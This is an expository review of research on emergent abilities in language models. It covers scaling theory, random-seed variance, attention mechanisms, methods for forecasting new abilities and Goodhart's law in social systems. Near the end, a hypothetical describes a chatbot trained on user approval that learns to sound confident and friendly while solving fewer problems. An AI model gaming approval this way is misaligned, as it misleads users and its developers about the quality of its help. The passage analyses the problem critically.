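Suppose a model suddenly learned to convert ounces to grams after training on 100 million tokens. It would go from failing a test of that skill to passing it, while its average loss would barely change. If it learned thousands of other skills at different times, the small drops in loss would combine into a smooth curve.

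The curve takes the form of a scaling law if the usefulness of skills falls off in a particular way. Michaud and colleagues assume that the kth most common skill is needed on a share of tokens

pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and α is a positive constant. If every skill saves the same amount of loss where it applies, the loss still to be removed after n skills is proportional to the sum of pₖ over all the skills not yet learned. That sum is roughly proportional to n^−α. If each skill also takes up the same number of parameters, a model with N parameters can hold a number of skills proportional to N, so that

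L(N) − L₀ ∝ N^−α

where L₀ is again the floor. Training data gives a slightly different result. A skill must occur often enough in the data for a model to learn it, so the number of skills learned from D tokens grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). For one family of language models, the team measured α at about 0.083. A tenfold increase in parameters would then cut the loss above the floor by about 17 per cent, and a tenfold increase in data by about 16.

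The same reasoning applies to test scores. A score will jump if the test depends on one skill, or on several that models learn at about the same scale, but it will climb gradually if the skills range from very common to very rare.

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built a set of 500 small tasks. In each, a network received 100 random zeros and ones and had to determine whether three particular positions contained an odd number of ones. The tasks differed in which positions mattered, and some came up much more often than others. On each task, the loss stayed flat and then fell sharply, while the average loss over all tasks followed the predicted power law. But the researchers had designed the data to consist of separate skills, and it was still unknown whether ordinary text does too.

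Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of this in Pythia, a family of open language models. They compared the loss of models of different sizes on about 10 million individual tokens. For some tokens, the loss fell sharply at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that the tokens in this larger group each depend on several quanta, much as some inherited traits depend on many genes. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since it can attribute a sudden improvement to one quantum and a gradual improvement to several. The team calls the idea that everything models learn is discrete "probably our riskiest assumption", and says that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

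They also grouped 10,000 predictions of the smallest Pythia model by how similarly they would change the model's parameters in training. Many of the groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicts that group size falls off with an exponent of 1.08. The team measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is consistent with the theory but also with quite different values.

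A smooth loss curve cannot show that the underlying skills arrive abruptly. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law for the frequency of subtasks, but in its account networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with parameter count but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still applies the quantization model to training runs that repeat a limited body of text, where further repetitions supply no new rare skills. This can explain why the gain from a bigger network depends on how much distinct text is available.

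A model may learn even a single fact in stages. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes research in which models learned new facts during further training. The models quickly formed a rough, inefficient circuit for retrieving a fact, then slowly improved it without changing its structure much.

### The same training with a different seed

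Michaud and colleagues trained only one model of each size, so they warn that a sharp drop in the loss on one token might be noise. They suggest training several models that differ only in their random seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, by Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues, reports results from hundreds of such runs.

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models all failed. Among larger models, some runs did well on the longer numbers and others did badly, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common score jumped.

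An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a successful run scores 90 per cent, a failed one scores 5 per cent, and the share of successful runs rises evenly over six model sizes.

| Model size | Successful runs | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 26% | 27.1% | 5% |
| 3 | 42% | 40.7% | 5% |
| 4 | 58% | 54.3% | 90% |
| 5 | 74% | 67.9% | 90% |
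| 6 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

The only notable change between the third and fourth sizes is that successes become the majority. If many laboratories each trained one model of every size, as developers usually do, about 44 per cent would see a single clean jump from failure to success, though not all at the same size. Most of the others would see at least one larger model fail where a smaller one had succeeded. Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of curve in their data, along with some that rose almost in a straight line.

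The two groups of runs remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst digit, a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring had not produced them. In one series, no model with two layers or fewer could handle the longer sums well, and a group of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. The team takes three layers as the minimum capacity for the skill. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so someone who trained one model of each size would probably have overestimated that minimum.

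Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing model with about 500 million parameters, and reset the weights in its last attention layer and output stage to random values. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using 80 random seeds for each mixture. When the questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most runs scored close to zero. At 10 per cent, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 runs did about as well as guessing or better.

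A score of zero is worse than guessing because a model must answer in the right form before it can be right even by luck. The runs therefore split mostly by whether the model had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question, and much less by its knowledge of the 57 subjects. At 10 per cent, the runs also formed separate groups when the team measured loss, and a statistical test showed that a single group was very unlikely. General training loss formed one smooth group, so two models could predict text about equally well while only one could handle the questions. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, relearned the format in every run with the same 10 per cent mixture.

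Which rule a model learns can also depend on chance. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules. One rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, as English requires, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and the other gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" With one mixture of training data, most three-layer models scored around 70 per cent on sentences that distinguish the rules. Six-layer models were more consistent in applying one rule. Most scored 100 per cent, but a few scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

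Random seeds may also explain some cases where performance falls before it improves. When Zhao and colleagues made their models wider on a counting task, the average score across all runs fell over part of the range and then rose, but the average among successful runs rose throughout. The dip came from a lower chance of success. Wu and Lo attribute similar curves to the difficulty of the questions, and a researcher with only one run of each size could not tell the two explanations apart.

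### Copying attention into an earlier model

Zhao and colleagues compared models mainly at the end of training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked when each run acquired an ability and what had changed inside the network. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. They counted a model as having an ability once it gave the correct next token the highest probability.

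One task was to repeat a string of digits. All ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, but some smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The other tasks were completing a word that had occurred before, continuing a numbered list, and working out from a sentence about Mary and John which of them received something. In each, the probability of the correct token rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

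Probability is a continuous measure, but a sharp rise in it does not by itself show that the underlying change was abrupt. If the loss on a token falls steadily from 8 to 4 to 0.1, the probability of the correct token rises from 0.03 per cent to 1.8 per cent to 90 per cent. Pythia's developers also saved copies of each model only every 1,000 steps for most of training, so a change that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous.

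The stronger evidence comes from an intervention. Baherwani and colleagues recorded each head's attention pattern in the first saved copy that could do a task. They then ran the copy saved just before it on the same text, forcing one head at a time to use the later pattern. When they replaced the patterns of the 16 heads with the greatest effect together, the earlier copy recovered most of the later copy's performance, even though its parameters had not changed. On the string of digits, one head had changed from spreading its attention almost evenly to focusing on the previous token, and another had begun to focus on the token to copy. These are the two parts of the mechanism that Olsson and colleagues described.

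The result suggests that the rest of the network could nearly do the task and mainly lacked the ability to find the relevant tokens. However, the intervention supplied that information for only one text, and the researchers chose the heads by their effect on that same text. The earlier model did not gain a lasting skill. The researchers went back only one saved copy, so the result does not show how long the other parts had taken to develop.

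Baherwani and colleagues then trained networks on artificial data for which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one task, each of 16 output digits depended on three of 16 input digits. The training loss fell in a series of abrupt drops, each coming as the network learned which inputs mattered for one more output. Runs with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders. When each output depended on eight inputs, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the correct inputs, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. Since the abrupt drops appear in the loss itself, the objection about probability does not apply to them.

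The artificial tasks also suggest why larger models learn sooner. Adding attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues think each head acts as a separate search for the right pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to find it early. This would explain why luck matters most in small models, but the team has not shown that it explains the Pythia results.

Even when the task was only to repeat a string, the same model learned to complete different strings at different times. The sets of important heads for different strings overlapped by about 23 per cent on average, compared with about 5 per cent if heads were used at random, so the strings relied partly on shared mechanisms. The researchers speculate that a model may learn how to copy all at once but learn separately when to copy.

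### Where this leaves the two sides

Some differences between models remain under continuous measures, so the choice of metric doesn't explain every jump in ability. Training runs with the same design, data and size can differ in whether the model gains an ability, and they still form two separate groups when scored by loss. The formation of induction heads and the steps in Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks also appear in the loss.

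Supporters of the threshold view have to accept that the size at which performance jumps in one series of models depends partly on luck. Some smaller models might have succeeded with another seed, so the minimum capacity may be much lower than the jump suggests. Grokking shows that sudden success can also follow a long period of hidden growth. A minimum capacity can still exist, as it did for the 40-digit sums, but finding it takes many runs.

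Whether a model gains an ability as a whole or in pieces depends on how finely we divide the ability. A particular attention pattern can form during a short stretch of training, while a broader skill, such as repeating any string, can still arrive piece by piece. The circular method of addition was a single mechanism, but it developed gradually. Three-digit addition in a large language model could have developed in any of these ways, and we can't tell which from its test scores.

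No laboratory has reported training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, with many different seeds. The 80 runs of Qwen started from a model that had already learned nearly everything it needed, and Baherwani and colleagues' largest models are more than 400 times smaller than GPT-3. Each of the well-known scores for three-digit addition comes from a single trained model, so nobody knows how often another 13-billion-parameter run would have scored far above 8 per cent. On the simple tasks studied so far, larger models succeeded more reliably. If this also holds for frontier models, new runs of the same model would share most established abilities and differ mainly in those it can only just perform.

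## How far new abilities can be forecast

Before an expensive training run, a developer can estimate a model's pretraining loss fairly well but is much less able to predict its abilities. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) describes this problem and argues that predictable overall performance encourages developers to build larger models, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to anticipate what will happen after release.

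A forecast of new abilities may predict the score a larger model will get on an existing test, when in a training run an ability will appear, or what people will discover that a finished model can do. Success at one kind of forecast does not carry over to the others. A laboratory might correctly forecast its next model's score in school mathematics without foreseeing that the model could break into a company's network.

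### Fine-tuning small models to see an ability early

When every existing model scores no better than guessing on a task, forecasters have no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, created a trend by fine-tuning small models on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models began to beat guessing at a higher pretraining loss than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt, so the ability appeared in weaker models. Fine-tuning on more examples made it appear in even weaker models.

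The forecasting method works as follows:

1. The researchers take copies of a small model from different points in its training and fine-tune each copy on several amounts of data.
2. For each amount of data D, they estimate the loss E at which scores start to rise. They assume that a model with pretraining loss L scores B + A·max(E − L, 0), which is flat at B until the loss falls below E and then climbs in a straight line.
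3. They fit a curve to the way E changes with the amount of data, E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants.
4. They extend this curve down to the handful of examples that a prompt contains. The result is the loss at which a model should begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

Suppose scores start to rise at a loss of 2.3 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, at 2.2 after 1,000, and at 2.1 after 100. Continuing the pattern to 10 examples gives a forecast of 2.0.

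Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open family of language models, using four tests: MMLU, school mathematics problems, commonsense questions, and judging whether sentences are grammatical. They made forecasts from copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, which did little or no better than guessing, and checked the forecasts against the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tests, the forecast of the loss at which scores would start to rise was off by less than 0.1.

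The team tested how far ahead the method can forecast by withholding the later copies of the small model. On MMLU, the first model to beat guessing used 4.3 times as much computation as the most advanced copy needed for a successful forecast. The ratio was 3.9 for mathematics, 2.3 for grammar and 1.9 for commonsense questions. OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's scores from models that used 1,000 times less computation, but small models had already begun to improve on those tasks.

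An error of 0.1 matters, because Snell and colleagues estimated that lowering the loss by about 0.15 for LLaMA 2, a family of models from Meta, would take a model more than four times as large. The larger OpenLLaMA models also existed already, so the team was able to compare several formulas by how well they matched the known results. Someone forecasting the abilities of a model not yet built would have to choose a formula without those results.

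The team made one forecast it could not check. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 per cent of a set of hard programming problems. The method predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta kept the same training data.

Fine-tuning requires someone to name the ability and collect examples of it. Snell and colleagues also think it may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to software agents. These tasks could include some of the abilities that worry people most.

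### Counting rare successes

A small model may succeed so rarely that it scores zero on an ordinary test. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, therefore let models try each problem until they solved it, up to about 100,000 attempts. If a model first succeeds on attempt 20,000, its estimated success rate is 0.005 per cent.

The team expected the success rate P to follow the same kind of formula that Schaeffer and colleagues had used in 2023:

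P(N) = e^(−c·N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. Taking logarithms twice gives

log(−log P) = log c − α·log N

which is a straight line when plotted against log N. Suppose that −log P halves with every tenfold increase in size. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts is then followed by models that succeed 0.3, 5.6 and 24 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts would reveal the 300-fold improvement between the first two, which an ordinary test would probably miss.

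Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data and used the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rates of those with 2.4 billion. They fitted a separate curve to each problem, because models improve sooner on easy problems than on hard ones. They also used the loss on correct answers to help forecast success on problems that the small models almost never solved.

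| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast | Forecast error, relative to actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, first series | 5.990% | 5.987% | −0.05% |
| Writing code, second series | 4.279% | 4.402% | +2.9% |
| Questions about dates, second series | 0.346% | 0.352% | +1.7% |
| Naming films from emojis, second series | 0.261% | 0.311% | +19% |

The near-perfect forecast in the first row is the best of the four. All four are short extrapolations, since the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest. Still, the emoji task is a well-known example of a supposed jump, and small models improved on it steadily before an ordinary test would have shown any progress.

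Other tasks did not follow the formula. The team tested models on eight tasks that required them to pick up strange patterns from examples in the prompt. On five, performance improved faster with size than the formula predicts, so a straight-line forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. On the other three, some small models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts at a question.

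Hu and colleagues showed mathematically that a common explanation for sudden improvement, that a task needs several steps, cannot account for the five faster curves. If each step follows the formula, progress on the whole task slows relative to the formula, because the hardest step eventually limits performance. They suggest that a network may contain several mechanisms for the same task, with a better one taking over as the model grows. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the data more closely, but it had more constants to adjust, and the team did not look for the mechanisms inside the networks. If this explanation is right, early progress may be a poor guide to later progress, because different mechanisms produce them.

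### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Repeated attempts do not help forecast ability on multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing at random will soon pick the right option. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied these questions in five model families and traced each step from a model's raw probabilities to its score.

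The calculation starts with the probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation on about 90 per cent of questions. The next step divides the probability by the total for all the listed options, after which only about 40 per cent of questions had a correlation that strong. Marking the model right only if the correct option had the highest probability weakened the relationship further.

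Division makes the score harder to forecast because the result then depends on the wrong options too. Suppose that the probability of the correct option rises from 2 to 4 to 8 per cent in three successively larger models, while that of the most probable wrong option goes from 1 to 6 to 5 per cent. The first model is right, the second is wrong and the third is right, although the probability of the correct option doubled each time. To forecast the score, a researcher would also have to forecast the probability of each wrong option.

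Switching to the Brier score did not restore the lost correlation, even though Schaeffer's team had used that score in 2023 to remove apparent jumps from LaMDA's results. A metric can therefore make a curve smoother without making it easier to extrapolate.

The 2024 analysis was done one question at a time, and some of the irregularity would cancel out over a whole test. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a finding by Gadre and colleagues that averages over dozens of benchmarks follow clearer trends than single tasks. But such an average does little to help forecast one particular ability.

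Wu and Lo made forecasts from groups of questions, a compromise between using single questions and whole tests. They sorted questions into easy, medium and hard groups and fitted separate curves to the easy and hard ones, using only models below the point where accuracy jumps. They then averaged the two curves and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, arithmetic and the Persian questions, this predicted the rise better than an S-shaped curve fitted to the overall score. However, they had chosen the shapes of the curves to suit patterns they had already seen across small and large models, so the method might do worse on a test that no model has yet passed.

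### How often the fitted trends hold

Successful forecasts on a few tasks could mislead if researchers tend to report the cases that work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked all 46 tasks from the study by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them (39 per cent), scores followed a simple trend as pretraining loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, varied too much, showed no trend, or suddenly shot up.

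The 61 per cent figure comes from one collection of tasks and one type of curve, so it does not mean that 61 per cent of abilities are unpredictable. Some of the irregularity also came from how researchers ran the tests. For example, one group of models showed no trend on a set of yes-or-no questions because their losses were too similar, but a group with a wider range of losses did. Scores on a set of commonsense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which offered more answer options.

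These examples suggest that better experiments would make more abilities predictable, but also that a good fit in one laboratory may not hold in another. Even the choice of text for measuring loss can change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of training data by how quickly models improved at answering questions in a conversation. One set looked better when they measured loss on web text, and the other when they measured it on computer code.

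*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pretraining loss have similar abilities, even if their size or architecture differs, as long as they are trained on the same data. This would support forecasts based on a threshold in loss, but only until the developer changes the data.

Outsiders often cannot check published scaling trends. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 scaling papers and found that most left out details needed to reproduce their curves.

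### When an ability will appear during training

A developer could watch a model during training for signs that an ability is about to form. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on the ability to continue a repeated sequence, which depends on induction heads. The work is a single-author preprint, and its main experiments use transformers with only two layers, trained on artificial languages.

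Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random seed. They gained the ability after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. The warning sign was the appearance of the earlier attention head that records the previous token, because an induction head depends on that head's output. Models that formed this head sooner also gained the ability sooner, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 means identical order. The median warning came 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15 per cent of the training up to that point.

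A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, by which time the ability was already appearing. A forecast can therefore have a high correlation and still come too late to be useful.

Howe used half the models to set a margin of error and tested it on the other 15. In all of them, the ability appeared within 150 steps of the forecast. The models did not differ much, so someone who ignored the warning sign and guessed 6,525 steps for every model would have been off by at most 875 steps. Using the sign was considerably more accurate, but a rough forecast was possible without it.

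A warning system also has to avoid false alarms. Howe trained 10 models on text without repetition and five with a single layer. None of these models could develop the ability, and the sign produced no false alarms. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token was useful for other reasons, and the sign appeared in all 10 models that had been prevented from gaining the ability. Howe eliminated these false alarms by also requiring a slight improvement in copying. The combined rule gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the models that did gain the ability.

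Howe fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on new models, and the forecasts held up. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different language. But halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, more than doubled the delay between the sign and the ability. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a ratio, predicting that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the number of steps at which the sign appeared. This prediction was correct in all five runs of a further test.

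The ratio is much less precise. If the sign appears at step 5,500, the ability should follow between steps 6,105 and 7,480, an interval of 1,375 steps instead of 300. That interval covers most of the range over which the original 30 models gained the ability.

Howe also found that the sign appeared before the ability in three families of public language models, but each family had only one training run per configuration, so Howe could not test whether the sign predicts differences between seeds. To forecast an ability this way in a frontier model, a developer would first need to know which internal change precedes it. Researchers know this for induction heads but not for most dangerous abilities. The developer would also need comparison runs in which the ability cannot form, to measure false alarms, and these would be expensive at that size.

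### What people will find a released model able to do

A forecast of a released model's abilities has to allow for the further training, tools and instructions that developers add after pretraining. It also has to allow for users trying tasks that nobody included in the tests.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives internal measurements that show how far pretraining loss helps to forecast new abilities. It reports the models' loss, which it calls "log-perplexity", on a private set of computer code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce major results on open problems in mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the later model.

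The essay says it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those levels. It predicts more transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but its author does not know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not yet be testing for them. A leading developer is thus describing the same puzzle that Ganguli and colleagues described four years earlier.

The loss figures have weaknesses even as a general guide. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He attributes most of the progress between them to later training stages and the shift to reasoning models. OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its loss. Mowshowitz also questions how much of the mathematical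 breakthrough came from lower loss, since many other things improved at the same time.

Broad indices avoid some of these problems because they measure finished models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. A trend in such an index can show roughly how fast models are improving, though a new model may still depart from the trend, as Claude Mythos Preview did on Epoch AI's scale of cyber skills. Forecasters also cannot tell from an index which ability will come next, because very different sets of skills can produce the same score.

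Forecasts based on benchmarks may also be wrong about ordinary work. The evaluation organisation METR measures tasks by how long they would take a person, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with a given chance of success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares internal data from OpenAI with extrapolations of METR's results using the Epoch index, and with the AI 2027 scenario, a detailed prediction of very rapid progress. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than either forecast had implied. Naam thinks one reason is that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

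A forecast may be right about benchmarks but wrong about office work, and one that correctly predicts the overall improvement could still be badly wrong about each kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March and 46 per cent in October. In a breakdown by type of work, they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. These figures are the company's own estimates, and four months of data from one company cannot establish a long-term trend.

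### Forecasts registered before a frontier run

Howe, and also Hu and colleagues, made some forecasts before they had the results, but these were for small models and abilities that researchers already knew about. To find out whether anyone can forecast new abilities in the largest models, a developer and several outside groups would have to commit to forecasts before a frontier training run begins.

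Each forecaster would give an independent body a dated list of named abilities. Each entry would specify the test, the score that counts as success, the probability of reaching it, and a deadline. It would also state what testers may do to bring out the ability, such as fine-tuning the model or letting it make many attempts. The list should include abilities on which all existing models score no better than guessing, since these are the ones in dispute. It should also include some that the forecaster does not expect to appear, so that no one can avoid missing an ability by predicting that all of them will appear.

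After the run, independent testers would check every entry and publish all the results. They could score each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the ability appeared and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an ability an 80 per cent chance would score 0.04 if it appeared and 0.64 if it did not. Someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. A useful method would have to score lower than both that and a simple extension of past trends.

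The testers should also record any important abilities that people discover during the following year that were on nobody's list, because a forecaster could do well on every listed ability and still miss the most important one.

One run would not be enough, because its result could depend on the random seed. If forecasters repeatedly beat the simple methods on abilities that smaller models lacked, it would be hard to argue that such abilities are unpredictable. If they repeatedly failed, even with access to the smaller models and their internal workings, that would be much better evidence of unpredictability than a surprising curve noticed afterwards.

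## The case that loops with people are harder to predict than industrial processes

Even a perfect forecast of a new model's abilities would not predict how people will respond to them. On one view, that response is harder to predict than any industrial process, because engineers' methods rest on assumptions that are true of chemicals but not of people.

### How engineers predict a reactor

Consider a tank in which a chemical reaction gives off heat while water runs through a cooling coil. Let T be the number of degrees above the target temperature, and u the extra flow of cooling water in litres per second. An engineer can write the temperature one minute later as

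Tₙ₊₁ = a·Tₙ − b·uₙ + eₙ

where a is the share of the excess heat that remains after a minute, b is the number of degrees that one extra litre per second removes, and e is noise, the sum of many small disturbances.

To estimate a and b, the engineer opens the valve by known amounts, records the temperature, and chooses the values that minimise the forecast errors. MathWorks, which makes engineering software, advises using inputs that adequately excite the system's dynamics. If nobody moves the valve, the records contain no information about b. Suppose these trials give a = 0.8 and b = 2. A reactor that is 5 degrees too hot will then cool to about 4 degrees above target by itself, to 2 with one extra litre per second, and to the target with two. As Diehl (2014) explains in lecture notes, a good model can be used for both prediction and control.

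Engineers detect drift with a control chart, on which they can plot forecast errors. NIST, the American standards institute, describes a chart with a centre line at the average and a limit on each side, and nearly all readings stay between the limits while the process is stable. If chance alone would put only one reading in a thousand above the upper limit, a reading above it is a good reason to look for a cause. IEEE's *Control charts* sets the limits at three standard deviations from the average. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* adds that engineers calculate the limits from past data and check whether the process was stable when those data were collected.

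Patterns inside the limits can also show that a process has changed. Open Oregon's *Introduction to Control Charts* gives the example of 25 readings above the centre line followed by five below it. In the reactor, deposits on the coil would lower b, and more of the errors would be on the hot side before any crossed a limit.

A chemical reaction does not change because somebody publishes a forecast of it, and an engineer can usually repeat a trial, compare one tank with another, and leave the equipment alone long enough to measure it. Even so, industrial plants still surprise their operators, sometimes disastrously.

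### People who react to the forecast

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) imagined a solvent bank that becomes insolvent because depositors hear a rumour that it already is and rush to withdraw their money. He contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction can influence. He also noted that some forecasts prove false because people act to prevent the predicted outcome.

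Merton's bank was a parable, but he also gave a historical example. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that they were strikebreakers. The exclusion left thousands of Black workers with few ways to find work other than strikebreaking. In industries where the unions admitted them, strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared.

Pedreschi and colleagues describe software that can have either effect. Ride-hailing services may mistake low ridership in poor and Black neighbourhoods for low demand. If they then send fewer cars there, ridership will fall further. A navigation app's forecast that a route will be fast becomes false when enough drivers take that route. In 2017, navigation apps directed drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, where traffic became so heavy that residents could not get out of their driveways.

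It is therefore well established that predictions can change behaviour. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), explained why this can ruin a model that has fitted the past well. Economic forecasters used an equation of the same kind as the reactor's:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy, x is government policy, e is noise, and θ stands for the coefficients that economists estimate from past data. But θ summarises the decisions of people who expect a certain kind of policy. If the government adopts a new policy rule, people revise their expectations and then their decisions, so θ changes. In the reactor, this would mean that b changed whenever the engineer adopted a new plan for using the valve.

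One of Lucas's examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Sellers notice that their own prices have risen before they know whether all prices have, so they produce more when inflation is higher than they expected. Suppose output rises above its trend by half the difference between actual and expected inflation, and everyone expects 2 per cent inflation. Output will be 1 per cent above trend in years with 4 per cent inflation and 1 per cent below trend in years with none. An economist who plots those years will find a stable line. If a government relies on that line and raises inflation to 4 per cent permanently, output will return to trend once people expect 4 per cent.

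Lucas accepted that forecasters did well over short periods, partly, he thought, because they adjusted their models' coefficients as new data came in. But if the coefficients drift, uncertainty about them grows with the length of the forecast, so a model's short-term accuracy is no evidence that it can predict the long-run effects of a new policy.

A similar problem could arise with a chatbot for students. Suppose a company finds that students who use it for an hour a week get better marks. The finding comes from a period when teachers assumed that students wrote their own essays. If every student gets the chatbot, teachers may set different work, and the finding will no longer apply.

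However, Lucas's argument applies to AI partly by analogy. In Estrella and Fuhrer's (1999) account of the theory, people must look ahead and be able to observe that the rule has changed. A chatbot's users may not notice that the company has replaced the model. Lucas also saw some hope of forecasting people's responses if a government follows rules that everyone knows and understands, but none if it makes a series of unannounced decisions. A company that updates its model without notice is closer to the second case.

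Lucas's sellers change their behaviour but remain sellers. The philosopher Ian Hacking describes a deeper change in *Making Up People*, an essay in the London Review of Books. When experts classify people, those people may come to see themselves and behave differently, until the classification no longer fits and the experts revise it. Hacking calls this the "looping effect".

His main case is multiple personality. A few psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, when a patient typically had two or three personalities. Therapists learned to look for more, television programmes spread the idea, and within a decade the average was 17. Measurements from 1970 would have been a poor basis for prediction because the condition itself later changed.

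Hacking does not claim that every category works this way. He rejects the idea that there were no "high-functioning autists" in 1950, calling it almost as absurd as saying that autism did not exist before doctors named it. But he thinks people could not yet live as high-functioning autists or see themselves that way. Labels from chatbots or recommendation systems may change people as psychiatric labels did, but Hacking's cases do not show that they do.

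### When a measure becomes a target

An engineer also relies on a thermometer to keep measuring temperature when it is used to control a process. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that social measures can fail as soon as they are used for control. In *Goodharts law* (2018), a reposted account of how the law got its name, he recalls that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 were bound to disturb the relationships that central banks relied on, but that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures of money the banks had chosen as targets. In 1975 he therefore proposed, as a joke, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is put on it for control purposes.

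Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the law is about regularities that can be real but depend on the institutions that existed when economists collected the data, not about false correlations.

Suppose that users of a chatbot give a thumbs-up to 50 of every 100 answers, and that 40 of those 50 solve the user's problem. The company concludes that 80 per cent of approved answers are good and trains the next model to win approval. The new model learns to sound confident and friendly, and users now approve 80 answers in 100. At the old rate, 64 of those would solve the problem, but only 48 do, eight more than before.

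Goodhart's law applies to industrial processes as well as people. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which pursuing a useful metric too far becomes ineffective or harmful. A controller that relies on a faulty thermometer can also spoil a batch, but nothing in the reactor gains from the false reading, whereas people often gain from a good score. *Social Physics* (Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues, 2026), a review of quantitative research on collective behaviour, raises this concern about citation counts, especially when rankings determine researchers' funding or jobs. But the law is a rule of thumb, and predicting how soon a measure will fail, or by how much, requires studying the particular case.

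### Chance events that do not fade

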